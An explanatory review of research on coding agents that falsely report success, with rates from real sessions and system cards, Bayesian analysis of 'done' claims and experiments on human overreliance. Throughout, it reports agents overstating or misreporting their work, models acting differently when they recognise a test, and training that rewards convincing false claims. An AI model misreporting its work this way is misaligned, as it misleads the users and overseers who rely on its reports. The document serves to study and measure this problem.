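Benchmarks use tasks that researchers chose, but Wenhao Yang and colleagues at Peking University and Microsoft studied real sessions between developers and coding agents for *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They drew 500 sessions at random from the SWE-chat collection, took one work report from each where they could, and kept the 435 that were within the study's scope. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the judgments.

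They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24 percent). Of those 162, 62 had one and 100 had two or more.

In one case they describe, a user reported errors about missing tables in a database. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables and told the user, "This ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked at the routine again only after the user objected. The routine had been discarding every instruction for creating a table because each block of instructions began with a comment. The agent had made the change it described, so checking its log for invented actions would have found none. Its mistake was to infer that the tables existed because the program now called the routine. The operators at Three Mile Island made the same inference from a command to its result.

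Errors like this one were the most common kind in a separate collection of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. Of those claims, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. The rest misreported a count or a test result, attributed evidence to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation, and a few claims had more than one of these faults. The mix of errors could be different in claims that nobody challenged.

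A report usually makes several claims, and one bad claim was enough to put it among the 162, so the rate per claim is lower than 37 percent. The accuracy scores Yang and colleagues give for an automated detector imply that roughly a fifth of the 2,356 claims in that test were unfaithful, though they do not state this figure. They also warn against treating 37 percent as the rate for all such reports. The developers in SWE-chat chose to log their sessions in public, which makes them early adopters. Some claims could not be settled from the records and did not count toward the 162, so the true share in the sample may be higher.

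In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of 20,574 sessions, which included SWE-chat. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and a second pass to discard episodes that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. In 22.58 percent of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by saying something was finished or working when the developer's next message showed that it was not.

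This percentage is a share of complaints, not a rate of false reports. It would have been higher if the agents had made fewer mistakes of other kinds, even with the same number of false reports. It also leaves out false reports that developers didn't notice, or noticed and fixed without complaining. The same episodes amount to about 18 per 100 sessions. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in about 37 of every 100 reports, using only one report from each session. Unchallenged false claims could explain the gap, though the two teams used different definitions and their sessions only partly overlapped.

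Tang and colleagues also found that the share of misreporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall number of problems per user message fell. When they analyzed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the share still rose in each, but by too little to rule out chance. Misreporting was more common at the command line (27 percent of episodes against 20 percent), and command-line sessions became more common over the period, so a change in how people used agents could account for part of the trend.

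### What a false report costs to put right

Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases after an agent gave a false or unsupported report. On average the user needed 4.3 further messages, and the agent spent 12.7 minutes responding and running tools. A few very long cases raise these averages. The median case took three messages and 5.6 minutes, while the slowest tenth took more than 32 minutes.

The measured time covered only the periods when the agent was working. It excluded the time between the agent's reply and the user's next message, when the user was reading, testing or thinking. If the user's time costs more than the agent's, the figures omit the most expensive part of the correction.

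Yang and colleagues also classed 40 percent of users' messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 18 percent in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was presumably annoyance that the software still did not work, which users would have felt even if the agent's report had been accurate.

Correcting a claim sometimes revealed something else to fix. One agent reported "Pending todos: 6 → 14" after adding four items to a list of six, and the user asked how the number had jumped. The agent recounted, then had to correct the total in a project file too. If the user hadn't asked, the wrong total would have stayed in the file for later agents to rely on.

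Agents seldom corrected themselves. Across all the kinds of trouble Tang and colleagues studied, the conversation showed a resolution in only 9 percent of episodes. In 91 percent of those resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 3 percent it did so unprompted. Most episodes only made extra work for the developer and reduced their trust, and fewer than one in ten damaged the system. Tang and colleagues attribute the limited damage to developers watching and stepping in early, and they doubt it will stay limited as people leave agents to work alone for longer.

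### Rates from the developers' own tests

AI companies also test for false reports and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe how a model behaved before its release. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 put Fable 5's rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6 percent. The rate for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 65.2 percent.

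That is a fourteenfold improvement. But OverclaimBench also tested Claude Fable 5, which falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 runs. The two results are compatible because summarizing code is a different task from reporting which of many files one has opened, and a model can improve greatly at one without improving as much at the other. Neither percentage measures the model's honesty in general. Both also describe an older model, since Anthropic announced its successor, Fable 5.2, in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

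Later models are not always more honest than earlier ones. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. This is different from falsely reporting success unprompted, but it is a reason not to assume steady progress.

Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 listed "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors seen in coding work. In a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

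Another weakness of developers' tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes one. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavior audit, reviewers using tools that read the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objected that the card gives little idea of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. If models report more honestly when they suspect a test, all the benchmark rates here are too low. Smyth and colleagues tried to limit the problem by wording their tasks like ordinary requests. The real sessions that Yang and Tang studied should be largely free of the problem.

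### Why agents report success they have not had

Most of these researchers suspect that the false claims come from how developers train the models. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, its developer has it attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and strengthens whatever behavior preceded the high scores. If the scorer sees only the final message, or can't tell from it whether the work was done, a convincing false claim of success scores as high as a true one. An honest admission that the work is unfinished may score lower than both. On a short task, the easiest way to appear finished is to do the work, but on a long and tedious one, it is easier to just claim success.

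Smyth and colleagues distinguish two ways training could produce an agent that falsely claims success. In specification gaming, false claims fool the scorer during training, so training directly rewards them. In goal misgeneralization, the training tasks are easy enough that the agent always does the work it reports, so training gives it no reason to prefer doing the work over claiming to have done it. The difference appears only when a user sets a harder task. Fixing specification gaming would require scorers that check what the agent actually did, while fixing goal misgeneralization would require harder training tasks, on which the agent might claim work it hasn't done.

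Some evidence suggests that scoring during training encourages false claims of success. OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and in OverclaimBench their reports were still misleading in 93.6 percent of incomplete reviews. Nobody has tested a version of GPT-5.6 without the change, so it may still have helped. Yang and colleagues cite another example, in which Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict what software tools would return, began adding assurances of success to its predictions during training. An AI judge gave these predictions higher scores, although they were no more accurate.

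Tang and colleagues make the related suggestion that training may improve agents' code more than their reporting, because developers can easily score whether code passes its tests but not whether an agent describes its work honestly. The rising share of misreporting among complaints fits this idea, but is open to the doubts already mentioned.

Among failed AppWorld runs with a declared result, Advani found that agents declared success in 88 percent of failures on the easiest tasks and 70 percent on the hardest. This fits the incentive account less well, because if agents overclaim to avoid hard work, false claims should be most common on the hardest tasks. An agent may fail an easy task without seeing any of the obvious errors it might run into on a hard one. In these false successes, agents often looked up information, changed nothing, and then declared the task complete.

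Many false reports may therefore be mistakes that an agent could make without any incentive to misreport. Until it looked again, the agent that repaired the database had no record showing that its routine discarded the instructions. Overclaiming is harder to explain as ignorance, because the agent already has the log that contradicts its claim. But Smyth and colleagues deliberately defined overclaiming without reference to intent, and their experiment did not test what caused it.

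### What "done" is worth as evidence

A claim can be false fairly often and still be useful. Bayes' rule is a formula from probability for calculating how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It uses three numbers: how likely the belief was before the evidence, how often the evidence appears when the belief is true, and how often it appears when the belief is false.

Advani's customer-service runs supply most of what the calculation needs. Agents succeeded in 8,146 of 9,876 runs, so before reading the final message a user could expect success with a probability of 82.5 percent. Now the agent writes "done". Assume that agents announce every real success. The user could then be looking at any of 8,146 true announcements or 616 false ones, and the chance that this one is true is

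8,146 / (8,146 + 616) = 93.0 percent.

Written with probabilities instead of counts, where *S* stands for success, *F* for failure and *D* for the message "done", the same calculation is

P(*S* | *D*) = P(*D* | *S*) P(*S*) / [P(*D* | *S*) P(*S*) + P(*D* | *F*) P(*F*)]

= (1 × 0.825) / (1 × 0.825 + 0.356 × 0.175) = 0.93.

The vertical bar means "given", so P(*D* | *F*) is the probability that the agent writes "done" given that it has failed. Once the agent writes "done", the probability that it has failed drops from 17.5 percent to 7 percent, so about one "done" in fourteen is false.

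Advani sorted the closing messages of failed runs only, so the assumption that agents announce every success is a guess, but it makes little difference to the result. If agents announced only 90 percent of their successes, a run reported as "done" would still have a 92 percent chance of having succeeded. The ambiguous messages matter more. If customers took all 361 as claims of success, there would be 977 false announcements, and the chance would fall to 89 percent.

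The average also hides large differences between kinds of task. The table repeats the calculation for each kind, again on the assumption that agents announce every success.

| Tasks | Chance of success before the message | Chance of success after "done" |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 89% |
| Shop | 78% | 88% |
| Telecom | 89% | over 99% |
| All three together | 82.5% | 93% |

In the telecom tasks, where the customer could see the result, an agent's claim that it was done was almost always true. In the airline and shop tasks, about one such claim in nine was false.

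The strength of the evidence depends on how often the message appears after a success, divided by how often it appears after a failure. For all the customer-service runs together, this ratio is 1 / 0.356, or about 2.8. The odds of success before the message were 4.7 to 1, and multiplying them by 2.8 gives about 13 to 1, which is 93 percent again. Starting from the same 82.5 percent, a message from a model that claims success in 13 percent of its failures, as GPT-5.2 did, would raise the chance of success to 97 percent. The same message from a model that does so in 79 percent of its failures, as Qwen3-Max-Thinking did, would raise it only to 86 percent.

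The agent's underlying success rate matters just as much. If an agent succeeds at only 30 percent of some difficult kind of task, and still claims success in 36 percent of its failures, "done" means a 55 percent chance of success. AppWorld provides a real example that requires no assumption about how often agents announce success. In the two designs that Advani kept, agents declared a result in 2,468 runs. They declared success in 2,014 of these but had succeeded in only 589, and all the runs they declared failures were failures. A declaration of success therefore raised the chance of success from 24 percent to 29 percent. Today's models would start from a much higher success rate, but users also give them harder work.

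The same calculation shows that the light at Three Mile Island was no evidence about whether the relief valve had stuck open. Suppose, for illustration, that the valve sticks open one time in 50. The light goes out when the power to the valve goes off, whether the valve closes or sticks, so the ratio is exactly 1. The chance that the valve has closed is 98 percent both before and after the operator sees the light go out. The light could show only whether the power had gone off, because it would have stayed lit if the power had stayed on.

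By this measure "done" is better evidence than the light was, because agents sometimes admit failure, whereas the light could never show a stuck valve. But a customer who believed "done" in Advani's runs would have been wrong more often than an operator who believed the light. The customer would have been wrong 7 percent of the time and the operator 2 percent, using the invented figure of the valve sticking one time in 50. Operators could be right about the valve almost every time because it seldom stuck, and they could easily have credited the light.

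The hot drain pipe was much better evidence than the light. Even allowing for the old leak, a temperature as high as that morning's was far more likely if the valve was open than if it was shut.

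## Do explanations and confident wording make people accept wrong answers?

In its completion summary, an agent usually reports that the task is done and describes what it changed and why the change works, in fluent and confident prose. A reader might use these details to spot a mistake, or might just find them convincing. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly with AI answers to questions rather than reports of finished work.

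Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. To measure it, a researcher has to count separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If an explanation makes people accept more of both, it has made them more trusting without helping them tell which answers are wrong.

### Explanations that persuade

For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. The tasks were judging whether beer reviews were mostly positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering multiple-choice logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. An AI system recommended an answer to each item and showed its confidence. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, at 84 percent on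 the reviews and 65 percent on the LSAT questions.

Some participants saw only the recommendation and the confidence score, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a highlight on the words that supported the recommendation. For the LSAT questions, it was a sentence or two arguing for the recommended answer. One of the researchers wrote the arguments for the wrong answers and matched their tone to the arguments for the right ones.

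On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. People judged 88 percent of the beer reviews correctly with an explanation and 89 percent with the recommendation alone. Both groups did better than the AI alone (84 percent) or people alone (82 percent), so the recommendations helped, but explaining them did not help further.

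The book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving people's performance by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and they learned after every review whether they had judged it correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious errors and began to rely on it less.

The researchers also showed some people the case for the AI's second choice. When the AI's confidence was low, these people agreed with its recommendation less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. A person who doubts a recommendation still has to work out the right answer.

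### Explanations that make checking cheap

Explanations can also reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that earlier explanations had failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this with mazes, which are hard to solve but can be easy to check.

Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. In the first experiment, 170 people saw only the suggested exit, and another 170 also saw the path to it highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path ran through a wall. In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighting did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, people with the highlighting accepted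 fewer wrong suggestions. Their overall accuracy was also higher, so they were not simply rejecting more suggestions of every kind.

In a second experiment, people received the path as a list of moves, such as "left, up, right". To check it, they had to trace the moves on the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighting, and about as many as people who had no explanation.

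In another version, the path turned blue once it had crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. That shows people will reject an answer they know is wrong, but it is a poor guide to real systems, since an AI that could mark its own mistakes could usually avoid them.

In an experiment with 114 people, higher pay also reduced the number of wrong suggestions they accepted. Participants earned 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

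Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by costs and benefits: people check an answer when checking seems worth the effort. A simple inequality captures the idea. Let *p* be how likely the person thinks it is that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *k* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

*pdL* > *k*.

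Suppose someone knows that the AI is wrong about one maze in five, and can always find the right exit by checking. With 50 cents at stake, a check is worth 10 cents on average. With 1 cent at stake, it is worth 0.2 cents, and few people would trace a path through a large maze for that.

This reasoning can reconcile the two sets of results. The highlighted path lowered *k* because people could see at a glance whether it crossed a wall. A well-written argument for a wrong LSAT answer barely lowers *k*, since judging the argument is about as hard as answering the question. But it can lower *p*, the reader's own estimate of the chance of error, which makes checking seem less worthwhile.

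The maze experiments tested the effect of the effort of checking better than they tested persuasion. The researchers deliberately avoided anything likely to build trust. They referred to the system only as "the AI", called its answers suggestions and never gave its accuracy. The written moves also contained no argument, so the finding that they did not increase overreliance is weak evidence about the effect of fluent prose.

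Overreliance doesn't always result from weighing the effort of checking against the benefit. The airline pilots in Mosier and Skitka's experiments shut down a healthy engine without first checking the other fire indicators, even though the benefit of checking outweighed the effort.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

Neither of those studies used a chatbot. Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, and many also link to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both features on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether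 Theta's answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only an answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

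Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources given without an explanation were the only addition that clearly helped people tell the two apart, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones.

Participants could not tell right answers from wrong ones by the quality of the explanations. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well Theta justified its answers at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer, they wanted to ask one 65 percent of the time if it gave no explanation and 28 percent of the time if it did.

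Explanations can nevertheless make people more accurate overall. They raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 points. If agreement rates stayed the same for a better AI, explanations would produce more correct final answers whenever the AI was right more than about 30 percent of the time. With an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, people would be correct on 72 percent of questions with explanations and 63 percent without. Someone who accepted every answer would be correct on 90 percent. An explanation that increases overreliance may therefore still be worth keeping, though overreliance matters a great deal where a single wrong answer does serious harm.

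Of the 308 participants, 189 did not click on any link in the four questions that offered them. When the answer was wrong, people who opened at least one source ended up correct 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so the gap may partly reflect who was more careful. The gap is also surprisingly small. Although the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate, people who opened them still accepted the wrong answer 63 percent of the time.

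Being watched may make people check more. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while talking through their thoughts with a researcher, and the rate of clicking on sources was 64 percent, compared with 26 percent in the online experiment. The tasks differed in other ways too, but laboratory studies may well overstate how much people check when they are alone.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. Another explanation described skin as containing more water than the lungs, then listed skin at 64 percent water and the lungs at 83 percent.

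People agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Some evidently noticed the problem, as 19 people mentioned contradictions when asked about their choices. But the researchers had not planted the contradictions, which all came from three questions, so something else about those questions could explain part of the difference. Either way, most people accepted answers they could have refuted using figures in the same paragraph.

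### Length, confidence and doubt

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Mark Steyvers, Padhraic Smyth and others, provides evidence that an explanation can change a reader's mind just by being there, as well as by its content. In experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

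The study compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's internal confidence, which can be measured by the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. If the model's confidence in an answer is 60 percent and readers think it has an 80 percent chance of being right, the calibration gap, as the study defines it, is 20 points. People tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were when they read the models' default explanations.

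When the researchers adjusted the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, the calibration gap narrowed and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second result matters more for overreliance, because a warning attached to every answer could lower readers' confidence without helping them find the mistakes. The method depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, so it can't warn readers about mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

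The way a model expresses doubt also affects whether people accept its answers. Sunnie Kim led an earlier experiment, published in 2024, in which 404 people answered medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

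People can respond to a hedge by trusting the answer less or by checking it. Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, studied checking in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that phrases such as "I'm not sure…" motivate people to verify an answer, and found that verifying could improve the user's experience. Compared with people who checked the sources, people who checked an answer by reading the agent's explanation reported less trust in the answer, less reliance on it and a smoother process.

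This seems to conflict with the finding that explanations increase agreement. One possible reason is that people look for weaknesses when they read an explanation to check it, but read it as support when they have had no warning. Another is that the sources often confirmed the answer, which would give people good reason to trust it more. Lower trust is an improvement only if the answer is wrong. Rereading an agent's explanation is not verification by the definition used here, because it provides no evidence beyond the agent's statement.

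### How often people follow a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people follow wrong answers from a chatbot they can choose to consult. They ran three main experiments with seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

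Participants could chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in a window beside each question. Hidden instructions made the model give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident rationale in both cases. Participants could use the chat as much or as little as they liked, and they opened it for a little over half the questions. The table shows how often they followed the model's answer when they opened the chat.

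| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

In the last condition, participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They followed fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Participants received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which helped. The feedback alone would have revealed that the chatbot was often wrong.

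Shaw and Nave call accepting AI answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Across all the experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer, they accepted it in 73.2 percent of cases, which Shaw and Nave classed as surrender. People rejected the wrong answer and gave the right one in 19.7 percent of cases, and rejected it but still got the question wrong in 7.1 percent.

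These figures overstate how much harm the chatbot did, because many people would have made the same mistake without it. In the first experiment, people with no chatbot answered only 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. People with a chatbot set to give a wrong answer got 31.5 percent right, a drop of 14.3 points, but they opened the chat on only 52.8 percent of those questions. If the chatbot had no effect when left closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528) on the questions where people opened it.

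The label "surrender" also makes an assumption about how people reached their answers, which the experiments did not observe. Someone who thought hard about the chatbot's rationale and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, and so would someone who had already reached the same wrong answer alone. The measured rates do not depend on Shaw and Nave's broader theory, which describes AI as "System 3", a third mode of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their view that it is as influential in today's decisions as the other two.

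In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who received more wrong answers. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

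None of this shows that confident wording caused people to accept the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave varied whether the chatbot was right, but it sounded confident either way. To measure the effect of its tone, they would have needed a version that gave the same wrong answers hesitantly.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, studied how people behave when they accept a chatbot's mistakes. They recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people who used a GPT-4 chatbot to rank items by their usefulness for survival, summarize a 700-word article about sneezing, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 11 errors in the chatbot's account of the article and 20 in its travel advice, gave it a bad ranking of the survival items, and instructed it to defend these errors if anyone objected.

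For the article and the trip, the study measured overreliance as the share of planted errors left in a person's finished work. For the ranking, it compared how well people did with and without the chatbot, then rescaled the difference relative to other participants. It reports the scores as a spread for each task, and they can't be converted into a rate comparable to Shaw and Nave's 80 percent.

The trip planners who let more errors through tended to copy and paste five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. Those who caught more errors pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the article and travel tasks, people who relied less on the chatbot tended to spend time reading the instructions before using it.

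Nine people relied heavily on the chatbot even though they paused over the survival ranking, typed and deleted text, and questioned it. Their behavior could easily be mistaken for careful checking. The chatbot's false ranking listed a box of matches as the third most useful item to have on the moon, and one of the nine objected, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another participant wrote of a disagreement with the chatbot that "it convinced me".

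Liu and colleagues found these patterns by sorting short stretches of activity into 154 groups and keeping the ones that best matched overreliance scores. The study had only 77 people, so some of the patterns may not recur elsewhere. The 15-minute limit per task could also have encouraged both the copying and the mistakes. Still, the nine people who questioned the chatbot had noticed a problem but raised it with the system that had made the error, which shows why asking an AI system about its own answer is a weak test.

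### From answers to completion summaries

A completion summary that lists an agent's steps resembles the written moves in the maze experiment. Even if the list is accurate and complete, the user still has to compare each step with the files or the program, so the cost-benefit account predicts that the list will do little to reduce overreliance. If the steps are well written, they may increase it, as Theta's explanations did. Theta's explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions, the kind the developers used to get false work reports corrected.

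The comparison has limits, because a summary reports past actions that the reader did not see. People can work out the answer to the bat-and-ball question, or check Theta's answer about Brazil by dividing one population by the other, but they cannot use reasoning alone to determine whether an agent opened seven files or ten. They have to look outside the text unless the report contradicts itself or something they already know, as the miscounted to-do list did.

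An agent's actions leave a log, and its results leave files and database entries, so a claim about them is often simply true or false. These records can therefore be more conclusive than a web page about Brazil. Theta's sources reduced agreement with wrong answers even though most people never opened one, which suggests that access to outside evidence helps. But a log can run to thousands of lines, which makes *k* high.

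Hedging also works differently when an agent reports what it has done. A model answering a medical question may be unable to check its answer, in which case it can only say "I'm not sure." An agent that skipped three files has a record of which ones it opened, so an honest summary would name the skipped files instead of expressing general doubt. Few of the OverclaimBench reports on incomplete reviews disclosed what the agent had skipped.

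People could accept false summaries at a higher or lower rate than the 80 percent in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Their chatbot and Theta were both wrong about half the time, but in the customer-service runs that Advani analyzed, only about one in fourteen "done" reports was false. A user who has seen many accurate summaries has less reason to suspect the next one, which would raise acceptance. But a developer about to release a payments service has far more to lose than a participant playing for 20 cents, and so may check more. Kim and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply when people use AI to automate tasks.

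## How often do users check an agent's claimed success, and do the checks work?

A user can accept a false completion summary without checking it, or after checking something that could not have exposed the failure. A user can also have the evidence on the screen and fail to recognize it, as a few people did in the Berlin experiments. The chance of catching a false claim is therefore the product of three rates:

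P(catch) = P(check) × P(reveal | check) × P(recognize | reveal).

How often users catch a false claim of success depends on how often they check, how often a check turns up evidence of the failure, and how often they then see what the evidence means. Telling people to check more would raise the first rate but do little good if most of their checks could not reveal the failure.

### Programmers and a defect that passed the tests

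*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to all three rates in a laboratory study of 36 programmers. Each participant used a coding agent to build six small features in Python, such as a function that adds up a member's charges. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, ask the agent about it, and run a set of automated tests. The code had to pass these tests before they could submit a feature, but participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

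The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In two of the six tasks, the code was correct. In another two, it had an obvious error that made the tests fail and brought up a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, an error that the tests did not reveal. In the charges task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

Rerunning the example supplied with that task would not have exposed the defect. Neither would testing a cancelled charge, although the task included handling cancellations. A participant could have found the defect by reading the code, or by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance did not return to zero.

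One participant did nothing on the last task, which left 71 tasks with a silent defect. They ended as follows:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required tests | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
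| Fixed the defect after a revealing check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by another route | 2 |

Participants checked beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks (92 percent). In 35 of those 65 (54 percent), they produced evidence of the defect. They recognized it in 30 of those 35 (86 percent), which is 42 percent of all 71 tasks. They fixed 28 defects (39 percent), because they failed to repair four that they had recognized but fixed two others in another way, at least one of them by reading the code.

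Participants missed defects mostly because their checks didn't produce evidence of them. If participants had made an extra check every time, but their checks had been no better, they would have recognized 46 percent of the defects instead of 42. If every check they made had produced evidence of the defect, and they had recognized the defect from that evidence as often as before, they would have recognized 78 percent.

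Even the 92 percent figure overstates how often people checked independently, because it includes participants who only asked the agent to check its own code. All the participants also wore glasses that recorded where they looked. People who know they are being watched may check more, as Kim and colleagues' participants seemed to when the researchers sat beside them.

The overall result also depends on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 tasks. Only 1 participant in 12 fixed an error in another task, where code meant to merge overlapping class times also merged classes that ran back to back. To see that error, participants had to test a class that ended at the exact moment the next began. The researchers had not seen fix rates vary this widely when they piloted the tasks, and a different set of six defects could easily have produced a different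 average.

Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Knowing Python seems to have helped, but people who often used agents did no better than people who seldom did.

### Confidence, feedback and a recent failure

After each task, the programmers rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 79 percent of the tasks where the defect survived, they chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether the code worked, because it was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, averaging 4.30 against 4.12 in the first half of the session and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second.

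Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 when they had caught the defect and 3.49 when they had missed it. Of the sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves as more thorough on the one they caught. But participants gave these ratings after finishing, so finding a bug may have made them feel more thorough.

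Participants also spent longer on tasks where they found the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though they presumably spent some of that time repairing the code. They went without typing for 62 percent of the time on defects they fixed and 43 percent on those they missed, which could mean that they were reading or thinking. If so, measuring attention by keystrokes would have made some of the most careful participants look idle. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would find a defect.

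Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They made extra checks in 92 percent of tasks both times, so the improvement came from what they did when they checked. They produced evidence of the defect more often, and they recognized it in 19 of 20 cases, up from 11 of 15. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks and failed one, began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice could also have helped, and the study had no group without feedback for comparison.

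A visible failure may also have made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests that a single success was enough to put people at ease again, which would fit the older finding that people check more after a failure and then gradually less.

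This evidence is thin, however. The group with the intervening success had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The difference remained after they accounted for each task's difficulty, but a handful of different outcomes would have erased it.

Seeing a visible failure didn't help overall either. Participants fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same half of the session, and 40 percent of those that came after it. (The 12 and the 1 make only 37 percent, so the paper seems to have counted one task differently.) This comparison is also hard to interpret, because half of the "before" tasks were in the second half of the session, after everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

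### The passing tests as a status light

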